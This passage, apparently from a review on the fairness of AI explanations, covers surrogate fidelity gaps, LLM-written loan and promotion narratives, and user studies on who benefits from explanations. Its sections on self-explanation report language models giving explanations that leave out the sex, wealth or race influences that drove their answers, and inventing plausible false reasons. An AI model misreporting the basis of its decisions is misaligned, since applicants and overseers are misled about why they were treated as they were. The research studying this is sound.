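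The test failed on the law-student data because, without the other features, every model predicted the same result for every student. This left no variation in the predictions to explain, so the gaps were zero.

On the intensive-care data, ten of the 49 features remained. A model using them to predict a patient's sex had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' AUROC for predicting deaths fell from about 0.8 but stayed above 0.7. The gaps in agreement for the two global surrogates, which had been as large as 2.2 points, fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, the decision tree still had gaps in AUROC of up to 6.6 points.

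Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that gaps shrink when the data contain less information about the group. The result is compatible with that conclusion but could also have other causes. The new models predicted death for about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would have agreed with them about 97% of the time. Models with ten features are also easier to imitate than models with 49. Keeping ten random features would be a useful control to test whether the gaps shrink just as much.

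Checking features one at a time can also miss information that they carry together. In the concept shift simulation, C has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't identify a person's group by itself. But adding C to L raises the share of people whose group can be identified from 87% to more than 99.9%. A bank that checked only C would wrongly think it harmless to keep alongside L. Dropping L would remove the information about group, even if the bank kept C.

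### Thin data and overlapping groups

The density of data around a group's members depends on how closely they resemble other people in the data, as well as on the group's size. A small group whose members resemble the majority may have more similar cases than a larger group with unusual combinations of features. The simulation varied the group's size, but even its covariate shift left some advantaged people in the range where disadvantaged people were missing. It therefore provides little evidence about regions with hardly any data.

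Popoola and Sheppard argue that thinly populated regions of a model's internal representation are a main source of unequal explanations. In their account, a minority with few records occupies such a region, where the decision boundary is less reliable, and LIME and SHAP then give less accurate attributions for its members.

For their claim about minority patients, they repeatedly cite *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020). The paper's abstract doesn't mention patients or differences in the fidelity of explanations, so the claim remains unconfirmed and can't be used as evidence that thin data make explanations worse.

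The argument is plausible, but its conclusion doesn't always follow. Where data are thin, a model's predictions may be little more than guesses, but they can still be easy to imitate. Far enough from the data, many neural networks become linear, so a linear explanation can match the model's output almost perfectly before that output is converted to a probability. The explanation would then be faithful to a prediction that deserves no trust. In other cases, the network may bend sharply to fit a handful of unusual people, and explanations for those people would be poor.

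A direct test would measure each person's distance from the nearest training records and check whether fidelity falls as that distance grows, both within each group and between groups. If fidelity fell with distance at the same rate in every group, a minority's worse explanations could be due to its members being farther from the data on average. Balagopalan and colleagues raise the possibility that rare groups are harder to approximate, but they don't present it as a finding.

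Thin data are most likely where several attributes overlap, such as among older women from a small ethnic minority. Comparisons by one attribute at a time can miss these gaps completely. Suppose four groups of equal size have the following fidelities (the figures are invented):

| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Women | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

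Explanations for older men and younger women are 20 points less faithful than those for younger men and older women, but an auditor who compared only men with women and younger with older people would find no gap. This pattern could arise even with plenty of data if the groups followed different rules, for example if long working hours predicted a high income for younger men and older women but not for the other two groups.

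MESD, the measure for combined groups that Popoola and Sheppard describe, gives extra weight to the combinations that fare worst. It would detect a difference like this one only if the explanations also differed in stability, so it would not detect an explanation that is wrong in the same way every time.

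## When a language model writes the explanation

Few rejected loan applicants can do much with a list like "late payments −0.16, income −0.12". Some developers therefore give the list to a language model, which turns it into an explanation narrative, a short text addressed to the applicant. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) proposed this for SHAP in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* because they thought SHAP values were often too technical for users to understand or act on. The extra step can add errors, and if those errors are more common for women, women get worse explanations even when the SHAP values describe the black box equally well for both sexes.

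### From SHAP values to a narrative

Wannes Van den Bulck, Sofie Goethals and David Martens tested for such differences in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A random forest predicts how likely a bad outcome is, such as a loan default. If the probability reaches a threshold, the applicant gets the unfavourable decision.
2. SHAP gives each feature a value, and the software keeps the three features with the largest values in either direction.
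3. A prompt combines these three with the applicant's other details, the averages among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold.
4. The language model writes up to 250 words telling the applicant why the decision went against them, how each of the three features contributed and what to do next.

For one applicant in the German Credit data, the forest predicted a 70% risk, far above the 25% threshold. The narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the requested 48-month term as the main reason, since accepted applicants asked for about 18 months on average. It gave the low checking account balance as the second reason and added that the credit history had helped slightly. All of this matched the SHAP values.

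A language model needs the applicant's details to write a connected text like this one. But those details can also reveal the applicant's group, or match a common belief about borrowers that is false for this black box.

The researchers used four datasets. The decisions in the last three are hypothetical.

| Dataset | Unfavourable decision | Protected attributes | Unfavourable decisions in the test set |
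|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit denied | Sex, age, foreign worker | 134 of 200 |
| Saudi employees | Promotion denied | Sex, age, health problems | 125 of 235 |
| Portuguese students | Compulsory remedial classes | Sex, age, health | 100 of 130 |
| US law students | Law school admission refused | Sex, race | 585 of 4,086 |

The forests did not use the protected attributes. For each dataset, the researchers took 100 people with an unfavourable decision and had five language models write about them. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. To get enough cases, the researchers chose thresholds that gave most people the unfavourable decision in three of the four datasets. For students, a 10% risk of failing was enough for an unfavourable decision.

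A sixth language model then extracted the claims in each narrative, and the researchers compared them with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They scored faithfulness by whether a narrative gave the right feature values, the right direction for each of the three main features and the right order of importance. They also recorded which features each narrative mentioned, and compared the numbers of positive and negative words.

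Faithfulness here means agreement with the SHAP values and the applicant's file. A narrative can score 100% and still be wrong about the black box, because it repeats any error in the SHAP values.

### Separating a person's features from the group label

Narratives about women may differ from those about men because the women have different jobs and savings, or because the language model reacts to the word "female". To tell these causes apart, Van den Bulck and colleagues had each language model write about the same people with the protected attributes disclosed, withheld or swapped. In a swapped version, a woman's file stays the same except that it lists her as a man. This makes five comparisons possible, shown here for sex:

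| Comparison | One set of narratives | The other set | Possible cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Women, sex disclosed | Men, sex disclosed | Features or label |
| Indirect | Women, sex withheld | Men, sex withheld | Features |
| Disclosure | Women, sex disclosed | The same women, sex withheld | Disclosing the label |
| Direct | Women listed as men | The same women listed as women | Which label the file shows |
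| Value | Women listed as men | Actual men | Features |

GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 34% of its narratives about Saudi employees aged 21 to 30, and in 67% of those about older employees. The figure for the young employees barely changed, to 32%, when they were listed as older. Their narratives still gave the right direction much less often than those about actual older employees with matching protected attributes (31% against 68%). The age label had no visible effect, so the gap must come from the employees' other features.

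### Plausible falsehoods

Most of these errors concerned work experience. According to the SHAP values, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood, because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values.

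GPT-4o mini made this mistake for both sexes, but 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. It therefore gave the right direction for the most important feature for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women, which is worse than guessing at random. If experience was the most important feature for nearly all these employees, this mistake alone accounts for about 26 points of the 34-point gap between the sexes. A woman who received such a narrative would believe that she was denied the promotion because of her short experience, although it had helped her.

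The German Credit narratives have a similar problem with feature order. GPT-4o mini tended to put the checking account first even when another feature mattered more. The checking account was the top feature for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model named the right top feature for 90% of the men and 65% of the women.

Some language models also invented reasons for the unfavourable decision when the SHAP values contained none. For a third of the students, all three main features pushed towards passing, which can easily happen when a 10% risk is enough for the unfavourable decision. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then presented strengths as weaknesses. For example, they told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Such cases were more common among students in poor health than among the others (44% against 25%). Even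 with health withheld, Mistral Large gave the right directions less often for students in poor health (83% against 92%), and so did Ministral 14B (56% against 75%). A higher threshold would probably make such cases rarer, so the size of these gaps depends partly on the threshold chosen for the study.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. In explanations to Saudi employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had received few, which is the most common answer among employees who got the promotion. Withholding the protected attributes increased these errors from 6 to 20 of 38 cases. The share of correct feature values for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

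The next table shows each language model's average accuracy when the attributes were disclosed, and how many of the 19 significant differences in faithfulness came from that model.

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 3 |
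| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 11 |

The two most accurate models had no significant gaps, partly because they made so few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction wrong for only about 17 of 1,200 features, so its number of errors could hardly differ much between groups. This does not prove that its accuracy is exactly equal for all groups, but any gap in these data must be small.

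Some of the 19 differences may be due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each combination of dataset, language model, protected attribute and type of measure. The total and indirect comparisons each had about 100 such combinations, so up to five in each comparison would be expected to contain a significant result even if there were no real differences. Counting all measures, nine combinations did in the total comparison and five in the indirect one. The results for students in poor health come from the indirect comparison, so they need confirmation. The reversal of work experience is much better supported, because the researchers found the false sentences and several comparisons point to the same cause.

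### How the group label changes the content

The most faithful models still changed other parts of the narrative when they were given the group label. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers listed the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10%, so the label caused the difference.

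The disclaimer is only partly reassuring, because race may still have influenced the forest through other features.

Disclaimers also take up space in the narratives, which are limited to 250 words. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the less important features (those outside the top three), compared with 23.6% for narratives without one. For non-white applicants, the share was 14.7% when the protected attributes were disclosed and 28.0% when they were withheld. The law school data have only three of these features per person, so the loss is about 0.4 of a feature per narrative.

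Disclaimers that crowd out these features explain only part of that loss. Withholding the attributes cut the rate of disclaimers for non-white applicants from 38% to 8%. At the average shares of 10.7% and 23.6%, that drop would account for about 4 of the 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 must therefore have mentioned fewer of these features even in narratives without a disclaimer, and the study does not explain why.

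In the student data, GPT-4o mini made a more harmful kind of addition by mentioning health in 28% of the narratives about students in poor health and 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt stated that the forest had not used it. When the researchers gave healthy students the label "bad health", the share of their narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

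Labels also affected the tone. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured it as

Sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

GPT-4.1's narratives had an average score of 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, which means that 72% and 68.5% of the counted words were positive. Listing the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, and there was no significant difference between girls and boys when sex was withheld. The sex label is therefore the likely cause, but the effect is small, at less than one positive word in a text with twenty counted words.

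Some differences in content are acceptable. Narratives about law school applicants mentioned university grades more often when the grades were above average, and women more often had above-average grades. The researchers think this can be legitimate personalisation because it reflects the person's own record, unlike a disclaimer that depends on race.

### Justifications written for different names

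For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gautam Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario describes a person and a decision, and has two versions that differ only in the person's name or other signs of group membership. Veldanda asked five language models to justify the decision in both versions, without giving them SHAP values, and collected 400 pairs of explanations.

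Veldanda compared the two texts in each pair on eight measures, including the number of words, the number of separate reasons, the tone, the frequency of hedges such as "might", and the reading level. These measures describe style and detail, and can't be used to check whether a justification is true, because no model made the decision and so there are no real reasons to compare it with. The closest to a measure of faithfulness is a score for how much the text changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision, which he treats as a rough proxy.

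His main test checks whether the absolute differences exceed zero. Nearly any change of wording would produce that result, so the tiny p-values are no evidence of unequal treatment. The effect sizes, which range from 0.46 to 0.86, are no evidence of it either. They are the average absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of the absolute differences, and normally distributed noise with no group difference would give 1.32. A useful control would be to swap two names from the same group and see whether the texts differ just as much.

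Signed differences are more informative because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table gives the averages for two of the five measures Veldanda tested this way. A star marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in separate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
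| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| Combined minority traits minus majority | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Four of the 25 signed results have a star, and about one would be expected by chance. The fourth is a higher reading level for Muslims. The stars do not appear to account for the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which does, would accept all four only if each had a p-value of 0.008 or less. The result for Muslims and separate reasons has a p-value of 0.032, and the result that women got longer justifications in 60% of pairs has one close to 0.05, so both are above that threshold.

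The pairs are not independent either, because all five models used the same scenarios. The 40 pairs about religion come from only eight scenarios. If each scenario counted once, all eight would have to point in the same direction for a sign test to be significant.

The signed results are therefore not reliable evidence that any group gets worse justifications. They are weakest for race, which has the most pairs but no significant difference on any of the five measures. Across all pairs, the two texts in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, but the texts about racial minorities were only 2 words shorter than those about white people.

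Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in length, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other, but this may have a technical cause. Veldanda limited every response to 512 tokens (pieces of words) and deleted the model's preliminary reasoning before measuring the text. If that reasoning used up most of the limit, little room would have remained for the justification, whoever the person was.

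### When a language model explains its own decision

The language model increasingly makes the decision as well. A company might ask it to compare two job applicants and explain its choice. The explanation is then the model's account of its own behaviour, and involves no SHAP values or separate black-box model.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job. They asked 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, even though she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never sex.

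Their method turns this idea into a score. It uses a second language model to identify the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages or sexes, and to change one concept at a time.

Actual effect of a concept = average of D(answers after the change, answers before the change)

Implied effect of a concept = share of explanations that present it as an influence

Faithfulness = correlation between actual and implied effects across the concepts

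D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if each answer is equally common in both sets of the model's answers and grows as the two sets differ more.

One question describes a rich man who checks the oven temperature at a bake sale and a low-income man who asks for help with measurements. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64), but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03). GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question was −0.34.

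GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth seems to have triggered the model's safety training, so the omission did not simply hide a prejudice against the poor. On other questions, the explanations did hide a social bias.

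Across 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking means little. Both GPT models consistently left social identity out of their explanations, whether or not it had influenced the answer.

This does not show that explanations are less faithful for some groups, because Matton and colleagues scored faithfulness by concept, not by group. In the nursing example, the explanations for the man who loses and the woman who wins leave out the same influence. A comparison by sex might therefore find no gap in faithfulness, even though only the man has a reason to object.

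More recent models make similar omissions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and found effects of sex and race that the models' reasoning did not mention. The effects were small, at 3–5%, and varied between models. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning was the most explicit about demographic factors, and its only unmentioned hiring biases concerned race.

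Self-explanations can still be useful despite such omissions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted how a model would answer new questions, with and without seeing its explanations. For the best models, seeing the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Scoring this test separately for questions about men and questions about women would directly test for a gap between described groups, but no one appears to have done this yet.

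Any score of this kind would need repeated runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input. Matton and colleagues dealt with this variation by collecting 50 responses to each question.

### Explanations in different languages

There is more evidence on languages than on described groups. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test its faithfulness is to insert a mistake into it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text.

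In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a number in the last sentence of models' reasoning on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. A 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series gave the altered number as its answer in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in the other languages. They conclude that models depend more on their written reasoning outside English. But for an 8-billion-parameter model in the same series, English was in the middle of the range, and two Qwen models seldom copied the altered number in any language.

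Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, suggest that such differences arise because a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages with little training text. They tested four small models in eight languages by replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, the language with the least training text. As the hypothesis predicts, average reliance did not rise with less training text on questions that require calculation or logic.

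This result has two weaknesses. The models produced a usable chain of thought and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the usable Yoruba cases may not be typical. Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the variation in the amount of text, so the trend depends on few languages.

If the trend is real, it reverses the usual expectation that minorities get less faithful explanations. It still doesn't make Yoruba speakers better off, because the answers being explained may be less reliable. In a general-knowledge test by Zhao and colleagues, their largest model answered 84% of questions correctly in English and 40% in Yoruba. Whether an answer depends on the reasoning is also only one part of faithfulness. Resck and colleagues mention a study of several languages by Onyame and colleagues, in which models almost never disclosed that a misleading hint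 had been added to the question.

Differences can also arise within one language. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared prompts in African American English with the same prompts in Standard American English, and found differences in accuracy and in the sophistication and readability of the explanations. Sophistication and readability are measures of style, so they don't show whether the explanations were less faithful.

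Problems also arise when a language model summarises people's messages for staff who read a different language. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha et al., 2026) describes a customer who reports in Hindi that money has left their account but has not arrived. The model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, which could lead the bank's staff to investigate the wrong problem.

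Researchers gave two small models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to classify each text, copy out the words that served as evidence and explain the result in either the original language or English. In all 24 combinations of model, language and task, masking the chosen evidence changed the classification less often when the explanation was in English. When one model checked factual claims in Hindi, masking changed 58% of its classifications with Hindi explanations and 10% with English ones. Explaining in English hardly changed the accuracy of the classifications.

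The evidence alone was also more often enough to reproduce the classification. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models chose words that read like a good summary but had less influence on the result. Both changes could also occur if the instruction to write in English made the classifications less sensitive to masking in general. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show whether it did.

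## Why the same explanation helps some readers more than others

Two loan officers receive the same explanation of a model's output for the same applicant: late payments −0.16, income −0.12. The explanation matches the model exactly, but only one officer reads it correctly. The other thinks the applicant missed 16% of her payments. Only a test with readers can reveal this misunderstanding, and its result depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

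### Liking, understanding, predicting and deciding

An experimenter can ask the officers whether they like the explanation or feel they understand it, or she can test their understanding with questions that have right answers. She can also ask them to predict the model's decision on a new applicant, or let them decide on the loans themselves and count the good decisions. A reader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

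Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check a model's judgements of which internet comments were toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment. Participants then rated how well they understood the system and answered 12 questions about it. The correlation between rating and score was 0.01, so people who felt they understood the system scored no higher on average than the others.

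Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations and with none at all. The actionable explanations clearly improved performance, but the ratings did not differ significantly. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a loan experiment with 288 people. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would reverse the decision, harder to understand than lists of important features. People who saw counterfactual explanations still seemed to make better decisions than people without AI help, but the p-value of 0.015 was above the study's significance threshold of 0.01.

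Readers' beliefs influence ratings too. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) favoured explanations that fitted what they already knew or believed, and some considered any mention of gender, marriage or age irrelevant. If a model does use marital status, readers may give an accurate explanation a low rating because they dislike the model's use of it.

Asking people to predict the model's output avoids this problem but is likely to make explanations seem more useful than they are in practice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues point out that a prediction task makes people study the explanation, whereas people with a real decision to make may hardly look at it.

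### Average skill and benefit from the explanation

Suppose that officers with statistical training make the right decision in 80% of cases when they have an explanation, and other officers in 60% (the figures are invented). This doesn't show that the explanation works better for the trained officers. Without it, the two groups might score 70% and 50%, in which case it helps both by 10 points. The relevant figure is

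Difference in benefit = (group A with − group A without) − (group B with − group B without)

When an explanation helps one group of readers more than another, statisticians call this an interaction. To measure it, an experiment needs a condition without the explanation, or at least one with a different kind of explanation. Many studies have neither. Others have such a condition but test each group separately, find a significant benefit in only one group and conclude that the benefit differs. That conclusion can be wrong, because a smaller group is less likely to give a significant result even if its benefit is the same.

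### Technical background

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources managers in Germany. The managers first saw a dashboard that ranked job applicants without giving reasons, then a version with one of three explanations: the important features, a counterfactual or the general ranking criteria. Each time, they judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Kalff and Simbeck grouped the managers by AI literacy, meaning how well they said they could understand, use and criticise AI.

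The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation was added. A star marks a significant change. Guessing would give about 1.7.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

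The list of important features seems to have helped only managers with high self-rated literacy. Their gain of 1.37 points is probably inflated because this group happened to start unusually low. The other two high-literacy groups started at about 2.4 on the same dashboard. From that starting point, the gain would be just under one point, still far better than the small loss among managers with low literacy. The ranking criteria lowered the scores of all three groups by about half a point, with no sign of a difference between readers.

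Kalff and Simbeck report no test of the interaction. Every manager also saw the plain dashboard first, so repetition or tiredness may account for part of the changes. The managers rated their own literacy, and those who rated themselves highest gave the fewest correct answers before seeing any explanation. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence.

The managers' opinions of the dashboard improved with all three explanations, including the one that lowered every group's scores. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that explanations improve opinions only among people with at least moderate literacy. That conclusion is uncertain because the low-literacy group's ratings also rose, by 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other groups, and it had only about 30 people per explanation, half as many as the medium group.

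In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, explanations in words misled people without AI experience most often, with 73.3% switching to the wrong answer. Among people with AI experience, 36.9% switched after explanations in words, and bar charts misled them most often (59.0%). A difference in average skill can't explain why the format that misled people most often differed between the groups. These rates cover only the part of the data in which people could switch to a wrong suggestion.

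In the largest recent test of adding text to charts, inexperienced readers seemed to gain more from the text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts, with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. Both gains were smaller among people who used explanation tools more often, and the gain in felt understanding fell by 0.16 points with each step up the scale for frequency of use.

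The study tested this interaction properly, but only for participants' feelings. Frequent users tended to give higher ratings overall, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale. Nearly 60% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample, so some may have misunderstood the question. The gain in trust may also have little to do with understanding, because GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to include accuracy improvements from the source studies. According to the text next to one heat map, such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

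Earlier work mostly compared how people with different backgrounds react to explanations. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed showing the same explanation to related groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars. Ehsan and colleagues later compared people with and without an AI background and, according to a summary by Truss and colleagues, found that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 36-person study from 2023 in which only machine-learning experts improved their understanding of how a system learns. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more highly than experts did, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.082).

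### Knowledge of the subject

Doctors and teachers may know little about AI but a lot about the cases they judge. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices recruited online judged tutors' responses with the help of an AI system. The novices followed the system more, which made them more accurate overall but led them to make mistakes when it was wrong. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. These results show how the groups differ in their reliance on AI, but they don't show whether explanations change that difference.

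Studies of medical specialists have found small benefits or none. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with an AI system's predictions alone and then with explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 doctors, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The declines don't prove that explanations harm some dermatologists, because each doctor's score also varies by chance. To find out, researchers would have to retest the doctors and see whether the same ones got worse.

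The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which an AI prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a SmoothGrad heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In another experiment in the review, 118 participants without medical expertise understood counterfactual images better than LIME explanations. The two experiments used different explanations and measured different outcomes, so they don't establish that laypeople benefit more than specialists.

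*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiographers with students and found no significant difference in accuracy. The study did not separate newly qualified radiographers, who may be no more accurate than final-year students, from their more experienced colleagues.

### Enjoyment of effortful thinking

"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. In the best-known experiment on this trait and AI explanations, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with something similar in taste. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, made suggestions and explained them. Some interfaces showed both immediately, while others used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgements, for example by making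 people wait for the suggestion.

When the system was wrong, people without its help found the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time. With an immediate explanation, they found it 8% of the time, and with cognitive forcing, 27%. The next table splits participants at the median need for cognition and includes only cases in which the system was wrong.

| | High need, immediate explanation | High need, cognitive forcing | Low need, immediate explanation | Low need, cognitive forcing |
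|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the system to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking and could therefore increase inequality, but the evidence for this is weak. On finding the ingredient, people who enjoy thinking gained 21 points and the others gained 17. On the whole task, they gained 9 and 3 points respectively, and only the 9-point gain was statistically significant. But the difference between these two gains could easily be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published test results gives a p-value of about 0.15 for it.

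The groups differed much more clearly in average skill. Over all the questions, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) solved 44% and the others 23%. Surprisingly, the high-need group also followed the system more often when it was wrong. The others avoided some of its errors but made more of their own. With an immediate explanation, they chose a different wrong ingredient in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for the high-need group.

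Later results are mixed. Cau and Spano found no difference between people with a high and a low need for cognition in accuracy (p = 0.78) or mental effort (p = 0.47). If a typical participant decides 60% of cases correctly, Cau and Spano's estimate rules out an accuracy gap of more than about 5 percentage points. However, their tests compared the two groups' average performance, not how much each group benefited from explanations.

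Experiments on need for cognition have had mixed results. In a 2019 study by Millecamp and colleagues, explanations of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and others less confident, but a 2020 follow-up did not find a similar effect. Gajos and Mamykina reported in 2022 that people with a high need for cognition learned more about nutrition from explanations shown without a recommendation. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no influence of the trait on overreliance in a maze task.

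### Age, education and personality

Nimmo and colleagues looked for differences by age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Most results were null. Gender and experience were unrelated to engagement, trust, felt understanding and the test score. However, the null result for experience is only weak evidence about experts, because 95% of the participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

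Older people scored lower on the test, by about 2 points out of 15 for every additional 30 years of age. People who described themselves as more open to new ideas also scored slightly lower, for no obvious reason. Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped older people less or whether older people would have scored lower anyway. Some questions were about the software's controls, which younger participants may have learned faster.

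Truss and colleagues tested whether the benefit depended on education. The added text increased readers' sense of understanding equally at all levels of education (p = 0.69), but it increased trust more among people with higher degrees. The study excluded people with doctorates, and nearly 90% of the participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, so the range of education was limited. None of these experiments tested numeracy, although most explanations consist of numbers or charts.

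### Language and culture

Native and non-native speakers may also differ in schooling, income and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) avoids this problem by testing the same people in two languages. Bilingual participants saw 30 trivia questions with AI answers in English and 30 in German, French or Japanese. To estimate the risk of relying on wrong answers, the study multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. For the language model GPT-4o, this risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

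Part of this difference comes from the model, whose confident answers may be wrong more often in one language than in another. The experiment was also about the wording of answers, not explanations of a model. Its participants reported advanced language skills, so it can't show how people fare when they struggle with the language of an explanation.

Language models can also give some readers worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, found that models answered less accurately for users with less education or weaker English, and least accurately for users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. These results concern factual answers from models that are now several generations old, but they are a reason to test whether current models write worse explanations for the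 same groups.

Culture may affect which explanations people prefer, but there is hardly any evidence on this. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman suggest that people from collectivist cultures may prefer explanations that refer to social rules or the situation over ones that refer to the system's inner workings. They reviewed 206 studies in which people used AI explanations. Nearly 90% focused on explanations that refer to inner workings, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds.

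### Charts that some readers cannot see

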